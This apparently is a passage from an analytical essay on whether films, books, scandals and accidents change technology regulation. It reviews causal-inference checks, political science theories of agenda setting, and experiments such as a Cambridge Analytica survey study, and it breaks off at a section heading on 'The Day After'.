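# Do Mass Media Moments Change the Course of Technology Regulation?

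## What a media moment is, and how to tell whether it changed a rule

A media moment is a film, book, broadcast or exposed scandal that quickly brings a technology to wide public attention. A few are reputed to have changed the law. Popular accounts credit *Silent Spring* (1962), Rachel Carson's book about pesticides, with the American ban on DDT, and *The China Syndrome* (1979), a thriller about a near-disaster at a nuclear power plant, with halting the growth of nuclear power in the United States. They also trace a wave of privacy law to the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, when newspapers revealed that a political consultancy had obtained millions of Facebook users' data without their consent. *The Anxious Generation* (2024), in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for a decline in adolescents' mental health, has gained a similar reputation in debates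 about age limits.

Such claims matter in practice because technology regulation often stalls. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026) observe in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* that polarized electorates and entrenched interest groups make it hard to build broad coalitions on problems such as AI regulation, and they study corporate scandals as one thing that might break the deadlock. Reformers have good reason to produce media moments or wait for them if such moments reliably break it, but if famous moments mostly arrive when reform is already on its way, reformers may do better to put their effort elsewhere.

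A media moment changed a rule if the rule would have turned out differently without it. Nobody can observe that alternative directly, so any claim that a moment changed a rule needs indirect evidence.

### Four forms

A factual work, such as a book or documentary, presents evidence of a harm and often proposes a remedy. Its author chooses when to release it. Publication doesn't change the hazard, so any change that follows must come from the public's knowledge of the hazard or from some unrelated cause.

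Fiction can be more vivid, but opponents can reply that none of it happened. The nuclear industry prepared that reply before *The China Syndrome* reached theaters. According to Weimberg's essay of the same name (1981), a trade organization sent press kits to virtually every reviewer in the country, saying that nuclear plants were safe and the film's scenario was impossible.

Culpepper and colleagues define a scandal by three features: someone breaks a law or norm, the public learns of it, and intensive, disapproving coverage follows. A scandal therefore has a culprit. It also depends heavily on journalists' choices, since many acts that could have become scandals never do.

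An accident becomes a media moment when news coverage of it reaches people far from the site. Accidents are the standard example of what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden, uncommon event that reveals harm and draws the public and policymakers to a problem at the same time. Engineers and regulators would study a serious reactor accident even if no newspaper mentioned it, which sets accidents apart from books and films. To isolate the media's part, we therefore have to ask what would have happened if the accident had received little coverage, rather than if it had never happened.

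### From attention to a lasting rule

Between an audience and a working regulation lie seven steps:

1. Attention: people notice the technology and the harm that someone attributes to it.
2. Opinion: more people favor regulating it.
3. Salience: people come to feel that the issue is important, which is distinct from which policy they prefer.
4. Agenda: officials begin actively working on the problem, for instance through hearings, consultations and draft bills.
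5. Enactment: a legislature or agency adopts a rule.
6. Enforcement: regulators apply the rule by inspecting, fining or refusing licenses.
7. Durability: the change survives in law, in enforcement and in practice after attention has moved on.

A moment can succeed at one step and fail at the next. It can easily change opinion without raising salience, because a person can favor stricter rules on data and never think about them when voting. Culpepper and colleagues point out that if preferences shift but voters still consider the issue minor, politicians may see no reason to antagonize the industries that oppose a change.

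Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013) complain in *A Failure to Communicate* that researchers on political communication have documented many effects of media on the public but have rarely asked whether policy changed. An early exception is *Media and agenda setting* (Cook, Tyler and colleagues, 1983), an experiment that measured how a single media event affected the general public, interest group leaders and policymakers. Both the public and government policymakers changed their views of how important the issue was, and policy changed too. But the researchers concluded that the policy change came from collaboration between journalists and government staff, not from the shift in public opinion. An analyst with only an opinion poll and the text of the new policy would have seen attention, opinion and action in the expected order and wrongly concluded that the shift in opinion caused the policy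 change.

Reaching the agenda does not secure a law either. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats adoption as a separate achievement, in which one idea beats competing alternatives and becomes formal policy. Publicity may even slow adoption. Wolfe studied laws that the US Congress passed in 2005–06 and found that bills moved more slowly as media attention to them rose. The proposed explanation is that coverage draws in new participants, who bring their own definitions of the problem. Wolfe and colleagues add that coverage in this study affected how fast the process moved but had no direct effect on the probability of the outcome.

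Heavy news coverage of an issue can include little about the legislation meant to address it, as a Dutch case shows. Melenhorst (2015), in *The Media's Role in Lawmaking*, followed a law limiting the pay of senior officials in the public and semipublic sectors from its introduction in January 2011 to its publication in November 2012. The law did not concern technology, but Melenhorst chose it because it was covered so heavily that if the media influence lawmaking at all, the influence should be visible there. She collected 1,006 print articles and 32 broadcast items. Most of the coverage condemned particular salaries, such as those of hospital directors, and only 11 percent of all coverage mentioned the bill. Members of parliament proposed seventeen amendments, but only four articles discussed any of them, so the public heard little about the clauses that would decide which directors the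 law covered.

The last two steps are still undecided when a bill becomes law. Companies that lose the fight over a bill can still press for narrow interpretation, small enforcement budgets or later amendment, and by then the public has usually stopped paying attention. Culpepper and colleagues cite research on how business interests dilute legislation after it passes.

The steps can also happen in a different order. Official action makes news, and the news prompts more official action. Wolfe and colleagues describe such a loop in American crime policy in the mid-1980s: rising crime led to coverage and public concern, which led to new policy. The policy led to more coverage, and the cycle continued after crime had stopped rising.

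### Why "the film came out and the law followed" proves little

Popular articles about *The China Syndrome*, for example, say the film held back nuclear power. Gizmodo's *1979* says readers can thank the film for America's continued reliance on coal. The headline of Birth.Movies.Death.'s *How THE CHINA SYNDROME Brought Down The Nuclear Power Industry* (2019) is just as confident, but the article raises the questions of what public opinion would look like without the film and whether nuclear power would have expanded more. Those are the right questions, but we can't answer them from the sequence of events.

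A media moment's effect is hard to isolate when reform, or pressure for it, may already be under way. Krämer's *The Politics of Independence* (2013) reconstructs the film's production from draft scripts and press clippings. The screenwriter Mike Gray began the project in 1973 or 1974. Jane Fonda, the film's star, had been developing another film about Karen Silkwood, a plutonium worker who died in 1974 on her way to give a reporter evidence about her plant's safety. The studio merged the two projects. Jack Lemmon, who plays the plant supervisor, had campaigned for a California ballot measure on nuclear safety that voters rejected in June 1976. The antinuclear movement existed years before the film and supplied much of its material and some of its cast, so part of the film's apparent influence may have come from the movement.

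Another event may also coincide with the moment, as happened here. The film opened on March 16, 1979. Twelve days later, on March 28, the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost coolant and overheated, causing the best-known American nuclear accident. News reports borrowed the film's title, story and imagery to explain the accident. Krämer shows that the film was already a success with critics and audiences before then. That early success establishes attention, the first of the seven steps, but twelve days is too short to establish much more.

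Let R(f, a) be the strictness of nuclear regulation some years later, where f is 1 if the film comes out and 0 if it does not, and a is 1 if the accident happens and 0 if it does not. We can observe only R(1,1), because both happened. "The effect of the film" could mean R(1,1) − R(0,1), its effect given that the accident happened, or R(1,0) − R(0,0), its effect without the accident. These are equal only if the film and the accident did not strengthen or weaken each other's effects.

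Weimberg argued in 1981 that the film and the accident strongly reinforced each other. He was explaining political mobilization, not regulation. He compared the actual sequence with three imagined ones. If the film had come out after the accident, he thought, it would have looked like one more commercial dramatization of the news. If there had been no accident, the film would have passed as an unusual thriller. If there had been no film, the accident would have frightened people in Pennsylvania and remained a distant news story for everyone else. In his view, only the film followed by the accident gave people both an emotional stake in the danger and proof that it was real.

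If Weimberg is right, the film and the accident were each necessary for nearly all of the national effect. A historian could then truthfully give full credit to each, and dividing the credit into shares would make no sense. Weimberg sets out the counterfactuals clearly, but his answers are guesses based on thin evidence. To show that news coverage alone could not have mobilized the public, he notes that Americans had barely protested over gasoline lines, which they experienced at first hand, but a fuel shortage is a poor comparison for a radiation leak.

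Memory also biases the evidence. People remember *Silent Spring* because a change in the law followed it, and nobody keeps a list of the alarming documentaries that led to no change. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), Geddes showed the danger of choosing cases by their outcome in political science generally. She retested the arguments of three well-known studies on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, and each time she reached a different conclusion from the original.

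Suppose 100 technologies are each the subject of an exposé, and ten of them face a new law within five years. Suppose also that ten in every 100 technologies without an exposé face a new law in that time. The exposés made no difference, but a book about the ten that were followed by laws would still be full of striking stories.

Selection also affects which events become media moments in the first place. Culpepper and colleagues draw on research by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who found that political scandals break out more readily when the politician is already unpopular, and who stresses how much they depend on whether other news is competing for attention. If something similar holds for companies, scandals will cluster around industries that were already losing public favor and perhaps already heading for regulation.

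### Five checks

No single method covers all seven steps. Experiments can show that coverage changes people's opinions and how important they consider an issue, because researchers decide at random who sees it, but they end long before a legislature votes. Statistical studies can show whether official action tends to follow coverage across many issues and years, though some third factor may cause both. Case histories can follow one rule from the first complaint to the final text, but they don't show how typical that rule was. Five checks are the most useful for judging whether coverage changed a particular rule.

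The first step is to examine the trend before the media moment. Polls, bills, court cases and industry investment from the preceding years show which way things were moving. If they were already moving toward a law, the moment isn't needed to explain it, unless the trend sped up afterward. This check can miss a moment's effect, because the moment might have sustained a reform that would otherwise have faded, and the trend would then look unchanged.

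The next step is to look for other causes. An accident, an election, a court ruling or a change in prices may push regulation in the same direction as the media moment. The two may also share a cause, such as a social movement that inspires a film and lobbies for a law. Policy and public opinion can also shape the news. *Media Reflect! Policy, the Public, and the News* (Wlezien and Soroka, 2024) examined American newspaper coverage of defense, welfare and health spending over nearly four decades. It found that coverage reflected public preferences and government decisions more than it moved them, though it had some influence on both. A burst of articles just before a law passes may therefore be reporting a decision that legislators have, in effect, already made.

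Traces in the official record can connect the moment to the rule. Political scientists call this work process tracing: testing a causal claim about one case by following the documents and decisions that link the supposed cause to the outcome. *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* divides the task into showing that the first event took place, that the outcome occurred, and that the one caused the other. Popular accounts usually stop after the first two. Evidence on the third varies in strength:

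- A "hoop test" is one that a true claim must pass. If the drafters finished a rule before the book appeared, the book did not cause it. Passing proves little.
- A "smoking gun" strongly supports the claim when an investigator finds it, though its absence does not refute the claim. A memo in which an official orders a new clause because of a broadcast would count.
- A "straw in the wind" shifts the odds slightly in either direction.

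When a politician mentions a film or an article in debate, that is usually only weak evidence that it changed the rule. In the Dutch pay case, five of the eight members who spoke for their parties in the lower house referred to that day's newspapers. They told Melenhorst they did this to underline the need for the bill or for their own proposals, and one said the coverage was a rhetorical aid, not the reason for the content of the speech. The amendments continued arguments that predated the bill. But the media can also influence a law without being mentioned in debate. Years of reporting had persuaded politicians that high salaries were a pattern rather than isolated cases, and formerly critical parties voted for the bill partly because they feared how the press would treat a vote against it. One member believed the law would never have come about without media attention.

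The closest researchers can get to a real counterfactual is a comparable place or period without the media moment. They might look at a country where the film wasn't released, a similar industry that escaped exposure, or an earlier scare that drew little coverage. If regulation also tightened in those cases, the argument that the moment caused the change is much weaker. Clean comparisons are rare because publicity crosses borders and reaches nearly everyone in a country at once, leaving no unexposed group, and because countries differ in their courts, parties and industries.

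Finally, the content of the rule should match the message of the moment. The disaster in *The China Syndrome* results from shortcuts during construction and a corrupt safety inspection. A later rule on construction records would fit that story, while a rule on the distance between reactors and cities would suggest another source. A match is weaker evidence when many people were already making the same demand. A mismatch doesn't necessarily rule out influence, since media moments tend to draw attention to a problem that officials then have to solve. Melenhorst found this in the Netherlands, where journalists exposed the salaries but offered no legal remedy. In such a case, the moment may help explain why a law passed at all, even though its terms came from proposals already in circulation.

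## Theories of how public attention becomes regulation

Political scientists disagree about how a burst of publicity affects regulation. Some think publicity shapes new rules, while others think it mainly allows an existing proposal to pass. A few doubt that it has much effect. Their theories help in judging particular cases because each implies something that the evidence could contradict.

### The issue-attention cycle

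The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public interest in most American domestic problems rises and falls in a regular pattern that has little to do with whether the problem is getting worse. His issue-attention cycle has five stages:

1. Pre-problem: a bad condition exists, and some experts or interest groups may be alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this stage than they are once the public takes an interest.
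2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm: dramatic events, or something else, alert the public. People are frightened but also confident that society can soon fix the problem.
3. Realizing the cost: people gradually learn that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices from large groups. Smog, for instance, comes partly from cars that millions of people want to keep.
4. Decline: some people become discouraged, some avoid the subject because it threatens them, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering the second stage.
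5. Post-problem: the issue receives little attention, with occasional revivals. Agencies and programs founded during the enthusiasm almost always survive, and often have some effect.

Downs expected only some problems to follow this course. The likely ones harm a minority, usually less than 15 percent of the population, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting in themselves. It would count against the theory if the public worried about such a problem for many years without new events to revive its interest, or lost interest only once the problem was solved. The theory's timing is harder to refute because Downs allowed the stages to vary in length.

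The cause of the decline is also disputed. The political scientist Danny Hayes, quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012), attributes it more to journalism. He says reporters move on to fresher stories unless new events hold their interest, and they struggle to build a compelling story around consensus. If Hayes is right, attention could collapse before the public learns anything about costs.

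### Three streams and a policy window

Downs explains why attention fades, but not why some surges of attention produce a law before they fade and others don't. John Kingdon took up that question in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). As DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *During Disaster*, Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams. The problem stream contains the conditions competing for officials' attention, and the policy stream contains proposed solutions. The politics stream consists of the partisan makeup of government, the preferences of interest groups, and the national mood as elected officials perceive it. A policy window opens when the three streams come together, and advocates must then act quickly.

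Publicity mainly affects the problem stream. Officials already receive statistics and evaluations of existing programs, but Kingdon thought these often failed to get their attention without "a little push" from a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience.

Kingdon's theory therefore implies that a law passed soon after a media moment will draw on proposals made before that moment. The Dutch law on senior officials' pay fits, since its amendments continued older arguments. The theory would be wrong if legislatures regularly wrote major rules from scratch after a scandal, or passed them while the politics were hostile. Testing it in hindsight is unreliable, because a historian can nearly always find an open policy window once a law has passed. A fairer test would start before anyone knows the outcome, list the issues that have a ready proposal and favorable politics,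 and then see whether publicity leads to laws on those issues more often than on others.

Kingdon gave the media a small role. The Washington insiders he interviewed said news coverage mostly helped specialists communicate with one another. Wolfe and colleagues reply that these insiders were as likely to be the source of a story as its audience, and that advocates could hardly mobilize public opinion around an issue the media ignored.

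### Punctuated equilibrium

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that a government can attend to only a few issues at a time and leaves the rest to small communities of specialists, typically a legislative committee, an agency and the affected industry. These specialists tend to share a favorable picture of the technology, which Baumgartner and Jones call its policy image, and the rules barely change.

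The losers in such an arrangement have a reason to involve outsiders. They describe the issue differently, for example as a health risk instead of a source of growth, and use the media to reach a wider audience. They also look for a more sympathetic decision-making body, or venue, such as a different committee, a court, an agency or a state government. Each new participant generates news, which draws in more participants. Policy can then change a lot in a short time before stabilizing again, a pattern Baumgartner and Jones named punctuated equilibrium. According to Wolfe and colleagues, policies on nuclear power, pesticides and tobacco all changed after the issues spread to additional congressional committees, the courts and the media.

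Regulation that tightened in small steps as evidence of harm accumulated would contradict this theory. So would a sudden, large change by the original committee if its members still saw the technology the same way. The theory also suggests that countries with many venues will change policy more readily than countries with one.

Later research co-authored by Baumgartner suggests that there are limits to how much one film or leak can change a policy image. It found that Washington's policy experts already know most of the possible arguments and limit how far anyone can redefine an issue. Images do change over decades. A study of 50 years of American coverage of capital punishment, for instance, found that a new emphasis on innocent people facing execution appeared in the 1990s. But Wolfe and colleagues caution that such changes don't show that any single political or media actor can bring them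 about.

### What counts as a focusing event?

Kingdon's loose definition of a focusing event would cover a successful film or book, since either can become a powerful symbol. Thomas Birkland wanted a definition that researchers could measure. In work published in 1997 and 1998, he required an event to meet five conditions:

- It is sudden.
- It is relatively rare.
- It causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm in the future.
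- The harm is concentrated in a particular place or community of interest.
- The public and policymakers learn of it at virtually the same time.

Birkland's category of focusing events includes oil spills and reactor accidents but not books or films. The public and officials learn of such an event at the same time, so officials and companies have little time to prepare their own account. The event exposes a failure in existing policy, critics demand an explanation, and officials may learn how to prevent a recurrence. Birkland calls them "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will draw attention.

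He is more optimistic than Downs about what follows. DeLeo and colleagues, who include Birkland, give the example of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But they also report that policy windows open more often through accumulated experience than because of a single event. School shootings get on the agenda but don't often change policy, partly because advocates flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem. Even a new law may be little evidence that policymakers have learned from an event if it only gives more money to existing programs.

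If Birkland is right, events that meet his conditions should move officials more than equally harmful problems that emerge slowly. COVID-19 did not fully meet those conditions, because experts had expected something like it and its harms were not confined to one place. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of infectious diseases in *The New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* from 1995 to 2020, and found that the pandemic still had a profound effect on both. An event can evidently take over the agenda without meeting all of Birkland's conditions.

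Culpepper and colleagues want to widen the definition of a focusing event to include corporate scandals. They object that Birkland's conditions would exclude the 2008 financial crisis, because its harms were widespread and Goldman Sachs saw it coming well before the public did. In their view, an event is "focusing" if it concentrates public attention on a specific occurrence and elites struggle to control how the media present it. They also expect corporate scandals to unite people who usually disagree. A political scandal gives one party a reason to defend the accused, whereas all parties can denounce a company, unless its chief executive is a partisan figure. Few voters have settled views on technology policy, so many can still be persuaded.

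Under the wider definition, the claim that scandals attract attention is circular, because Culpepper and colleagues define a scandal partly by intensive coverage. Researchers can still test whether the coverage changes opinion, as Culpepper and colleagues did in an experiment with reports about Cambridge Analytica. To find out which misconduct attracts attention, researchers would also need to study misconduct that received little coverage.

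### Quiet politics

Culpepper's (2011) theory of quiet politics implies that publicity might strengthen regulation without changing anyone's opinion of it. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* examines the rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Takeovers can lead to layoffs, but the public rarely notices the rules that govern them. Political parties and legislatures therefore mostly stay out, and organized managers make the rules. Culpepper attributes the managers' success to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, rather than campaign donations.

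Governments often defer to business by referring technical questions to expert committees, and companies appoint many of the experts, as Culpepper (2021) describes in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*. Few people object when the issue gets little attention. Media coverage can make deference riskier for politicians by convincing them that voters are paying attention. Culpepper's chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012) predicts that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." The theory would be wrong if companies won as often on front-page issues as on obscure ones. A review titled *Quiet politics* (2011) gives the example of accounting firms' conflicts of interest, which drew little public interest until the energy company Enron collapsed. The industry's usual methods of influence then lost most of their effect.

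But business can also win fights that draw wide public attention. Culpepper notes that Swiss business groups lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay but helped defeat an inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small and medium-sized companies. He also thinks publicity is less useful to weaker groups when people don't get the same news. Because public attention is limited, voters can discipline policymakers on only a few issues at a time.

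Companies may help decide which issues the public notices. Heinrich argues in *Beyond formal politics* that companies' strategic communication can influence how salient an issue is and whether people see it as a problem at all. If so, low salience is partly a result of business power, and a simple correlation between the two can't show which caused which.

Culpepper and Lee extend the argument in their book *Billionaire Backlash*. According to Karpf's summary in *Book review billionaire backlash*, they argue that scandals can activate latent opinion and move political leaders to act. Grossmann, who interviews them in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*, points out that scandals have a mixed record of leading to policy change, especially in the United States.

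### Availability cascades

The theories discussed so far mostly treat publicity as a way to overcome neglect. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, warn that publicity can also produce bad rules. They begin with the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event more likely if examples come easily to mind. A striking event makes a danger easy to recall, and people talk about it. Those who know little adopt what others seem to believe. Some who have doubts keep quiet to avoid disapproval, which makes the danger seem even more certain to everyone else. Activists, officials, companies or journalists may deliberately start or intensify this process.

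Their main example is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a canal that a chemical company had filled with more than 21,000 tons of waste. Newspapers ran alarming stories in 1978, and a resident named Lois Gibbs organized a campaign that reached national television. In 1980 a panel appointed by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but its findings made little difference. President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families that May, and later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

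Kuran and Sunstein expect the strictness of rules to depend more on how vivid a danger is than on how large it is. They point out that some American safety regulations cost about $100,000 per life saved and others well over $10 million. They also expect a rule to survive after scientists discredit the fear behind it, because anyone who speaks against it risks unpopularity with little hope of changing minds. Evidence that governments routinely relaxed such rules when the science changed would count against their theory.

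The charge of misdirection holds only if the risk was small, a judgment Kuran and Sunstein base on the scientific reviews available in 1999. They also concede that people may reasonably care about more than the number of lives at stake, so cost per life saved can't settle which rules are mistaken. The Environmental Protection Agency was drafting an ambitious law on contamination before the 1978 coverage, although Kuran and Sunstein consider the publicity crucial to its passage. Kingdon would expect publicity to help pass a law that officials had already begun to write.

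Kuran and Sunstein also acknowledge that some cascades are helpful, because campaigns of this kind can overcome apathy and draw attention to serious problems that people had been afraid to raise.

### The media as followers

A more basic objection is that journalists mostly report what officials are already doing. Under Lance Bennett's indexing theory (1990), news coverage tends to follow disagreements among political elites. Reporters get much of their policy news from government sources, so they cover an issue mainly when officials disagree about it. On this view, coverage rises before a law passes because officials have begun to fight over it. Wlezien and Soroka's finding that spending coverage mostly reflected policy and public preferences is consistent with this view.

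The timing of coverage and official action can test this theory. If coverage often surged while officials were silent, and the officials then reversed course, the media would be doing more than following them. Corporate scandals are promising test cases because, as Culpepper and colleagues observe, they usually lack the signals from opposition politicians that start political scandals, and journalists have to guess what will interest the public. Even coverage that begins by following officials may prompt further policymaking, as in the loop that Wolfe and colleagues describe in American crime policy.

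### One leak, seven theories

Suppose a company sells a headband that uses a weak electric current to help people sleep. Three million people own one. A newspaper obtains an internal report showing that the company knew of 40 users who had seizures and did not tell the regulator. Until now, a standards committee made up mostly of manufacturers' engineers has set the safety rules. A bill requiring clinical trials before such devices go on sale has been pending in the legislature for two years.

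The theories imply different accounts of the leak from its first week. It clearly counts as a scandal under Culpepper and colleagues' account, but it fits Birkland's definition poorly because the seizures occurred one by one, even though the revelation was sudden. Bennett's indexing theory predicts that the story would fade unless officials began arguing about it, so hundreds of articles published before any official spoke would be evidence against the theory.

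If the story does keep growing, Baumgartner and Jones would look for a change of venue, such as a health committee or a court taking over because people had begun to see the headband as a medical device instead of a gadget. The theory of quiet politics doesn't require a new venue. The same engineers might accept a tougher standard simply because politicians were now watching them.

The text of the law would also help show which theory fits. The leak showed that the company hid reports of harm, so the obvious remedy is a duty to disclose them. If the legislature instead passed the old bill on clinical trials, that would support Kingdon. Kuran and Sunstein would worry about a ban. Forty seizures among three million owners is one in 75,000, and some of those people might have had seizures anyway. In a cascade, neurologists who pointed this out would look like apologists for the company, so most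 would stop. Downs would expect enthusiasm to fall once satisfied owners learned that trials could raise the headband's price or take it off the market.

The table below shows what each theory implies for a headband law. Some entries are inferences from the theory's mechanism. In particular, Kingdon's theory doesn't clearly predict whether the law would last, and Culpepper's implies that it would erode only if public attention faded.

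| Theory | Speed | Content | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-attention cycle | Soon after the leak, before the costs become clear | Ambitious, with costs underestimated | The new agency or program survives, with less public support |
| Policy window | Quick if the politics are favorable; otherwise no law | Mostly the existing bill on clinical trials | No clear prediction |
| Punctuated equilibrium | A long delay, then a large change | Reflects the new image of the headband and the powers of the new venue | Stable until another image and venue displace it |
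| Focusing events | During the short period of attention, and more likely after repeated incidents | Repairs the failure that the event exposed, or adds money to existing programs | Can last if it changes institutions |
| Quiet politics | While politicians think voters are watching | Stricter than manufacturers want | Weakens as technical decisions return to the committee |
| Availability cascade | Quick, even if scientific reviews are reassuring | Out of proportion to the measured risk, possibly a ban | Persists even if later studies clear the headband |
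| Media as followers | Set by officials' own timetable | What officials already intended | Depends on officials' commitment, whatever the coverage |

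## Experiments on readers and viewers

Most of the theories above assume that publicity changes what people want from government, or how much they care about it. Polls taken after a scandal can't easily test that assumption, because people who follow news of a company's misconduct may have already distrusted the company. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly choosing who sees the coverage. If the groups are large, they start out alike on average, so any later difference between them that is bigger than chance would produce must come from what they read or watched.

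### An article about Cambridge Analytica

Culpepper and colleagues applied this method to technology regulation. In March 2023 they surveyed people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and ten days later invited the same people back to read an article. 3,986 people completed both surveys. Some read an article about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, based on real press coverage. It reported that the consultancy had gained access to private information on as many as 87 million users through a Facebook app, and could use it to target voters. The others read a neutral piece about the ordinary business of a well-known company, such as Office Depot in the United States or Carrefour in France.

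Everyone then rated four statements from 1 (least support for regulation) to 5 (most support):

- The government should regulate companies such as Amazon, Facebook and Google more.
- Regulation should stop tech companies from profiting from people's private information.
- The government should stop tech companies from spreading false or harmful content, even if that limits what people can freely publish or read.
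- Regulation should increase even if it means fewer innovations like the iPhone.

The last two statements mention a cost, so the scale measures more than a general dislike of big companies.

The scandal article raised average support in all four countries, by 0.32 points in the United States and 0.10 in the United Kingdom. The score averages four answers, so the American effect is equivalent to a typical reader moving up slightly more than one step on one of the four statements, and the British effect to less than half a step. The researchers had expected no effect in the United States, where the largest technology companies are based.

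The scandal article had a larger effect on salience. The researchers asked people how important the regulation of technology companies was to them, again on a five-point scale, and the article raised the answer by 0.44 points across the four countries. This result is more useful for Culpepper's theory of quiet politics, in which business loses power when voters care about an issue.

The effect on support did not differ significantly between people on the left and right in any of the countries. That fits the prediction that corporate scandals unite people who usually disagree, although a modest difference could easily go undetected with samples of about 1,000 per country.

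Culpepper and colleagues also counted "strong" supporters of regulation, meaning people whose average score was above 4. Among centrists and conservatives who read the scandal article, the share rose from 36 percent in the first survey to 50 percent in the second. Among progressives it rose from 53 to 63 percent. These figures compare the same readers before and after, without a comparison to readers of the neutral article, so some of the rise could come from other news between the surveys or from answering the same questions twice. The cutoff also makes small changes look large, since a person who goes from 4.0 to 4.25 becomes a strong supporter.

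#### Did anger cause the change?

The article raised readers' anger by 1.58 points, and the researchers estimate that anger accounted for more than 99 percent of the article's effect on support, salience and willingness to take part in politics. This claim is weaker than the others because the researchers assigned the articles at random but could not assign the anger. Their estimate assumes that no unmeasured factor made some readers both angrier and more supportive of regulation. Someone whose own data had been stolen, for instance, might react more strongly in both ways, and the researchers would then attribute to anger an effect it did not produce.

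The reported numbers also fit together poorly. In a simple model, the effect that runs through anger equals the article's effect on anger multiplied by anger's effect on the outcome. For salience, this is 1.576 × 0.194, or about 0.31 points, which is 70 percent of the 0.44 points reported elsewhere in the study. The two figures may come from differently specified models, but the gap gives reason to doubt that anger explains nearly all of the effect.

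The article raised support for regulation by about 0.32 points among people who had felt little anger at technology companies in the first survey, but by only 0.13 among those who had felt a lot. This is good evidence against the rival explanation that scandals merely stir up people who were already furious. Part of the difference may arise because angry people already favored regulation, so their support had less room to rise.

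#### From reading to taking part

Participants also said how likely they were to protest, sign a petition, contact their representative or look for more information about technology policy in the coming year. The scandal article raised these intentions overall and in Germany and the United States, but the increases in France and the United Kingdom were not statistically significant. Stating an intention is much easier than acting on it, and the paper reports no later survey to check whether participants acted or whether any of the changes in opinion lasted.

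Readers who came to see the issue as more important had started with very low intentions to participate. Culpepper and colleagues see this as suggestive evidence that scandals can activate people who usually ignore politics. But they grouped these readers by how their answers changed, and people who give unusually low answers the first time tend to give higher ones the second time, whatever they read in between.

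The article mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, as the researchers acknowledge, so some readers may have been reacting to the lack of punishment instead of the misuse of data. The scandal was also five years old, and many participants had presumably heard of it in 2018, so the experiment may understate the effect of the original news. However, the researchers did not test how readers would respond if they also saw a company's defense, and they cite evidence that people fall back on party loyalties when they hear competing accounts.

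### Can a few articles change a national debate?

*How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) studied articles that people were free to ignore, whereas survey participants read what researchers give them. The researchers recruited 48 mostly small American media outlets, including *The Nation* and *The Progressive*, and 33 of these took part in the main experiments. In each experiment, two to five outlets prepared articles on the same subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major news on the subject, then flipped a coin to decide which week the articles would run. The other week served as the comparison.

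They ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016. On average, each one added about three articles to what the outlets would otherwise have published. Over the following six days, Americans wrote about 13,000 additional Twitter posts in the policy area, equal to 62.7 percent of an average day's volume, or about 10 percent of the volume over six days. The increase had disappeared by the sixth day, when the articles were getting about 96 percent fewer page views than on the day they came out.

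The articles also moved the balance of opinion on Twitter by 2.3 percentage points toward the position they took. King and colleagues caution that this need not mean anyone changed their mind. Suppose 1,000 people post about immigration in a normal week, with 500 on each side. New articles prompt another 100 people to post, and 75 of them agree with the articles. The share who agree rises from 50 percent to 52.3 percent, although nobody has switched sides.

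King's later study with Anand and colleagues (2025), *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, found little effect on policy views. The researchers worked with Focus Online, a large German news site. More than 15,000 readers volunteered for four experiments, on crime, unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap. They browsed a realistic copy of the site's homepage that the researchers controlled. Some saw a true item in the main news position, for example that crime had fallen for the fifth year in a row. Others saw a false version in which crime had risen for five years. For two further groups, the true or false item appeared as sponsored content from TruthExpress.de, an outlet the researchers had invented.

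As soon as a reader clicked or scrolled, the page closed and three questions appeared. Among those who had seen the true news item about crime, 68.5 percent correctly answered that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2 percent of those who had seen the false one. The sponsored version produced a gap of 23.7 points, even though its supposed publisher had no reputation. But readers of the true and false items gave almost the same answers when asked how safe they felt walking alone after dark, and whether they would allow facial recognition software for surveillance in public places. The other three topics also showed large effects on knowledge and effects close to zero on attitudes and policy preferences. The researchers corrected the false information immediately afterward.

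The findings are compatible because the two projects measured different things. King and colleagues measured how much the country talked about an issue, which can change a great deal while private opinions stay the same. Anand and colleagues asked individuals what they thought. They also compared a true story with a false one, so both groups read about crime. If reading anything about crime makes people want more surveillance, that effect would have been the same in both groups and the comparison would not have detected it. King and colleagues, by contrast, compared weeks with additional articles against weeks without them.

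The articles in the American experiments also had several days to spread, and the outlets promoted them, whereas the German readers saw a few sentences on a single page.

It is harder to explain why an article about Cambridge Analytica changed policy preferences when the items on Focus Online did not. One likely reason is that the Cambridge Analytica article matched the survey questions more closely. Learning that crime has fallen gives a reader little reason to change their mind about facial recognition, while a story about Facebook misusing data bears directly on whether to regulate Facebook. The scandal article was also longer and had an obvious culprit. No experiment here varied these features one at a time, so we can't say which of them mattered.

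### *The Day After*

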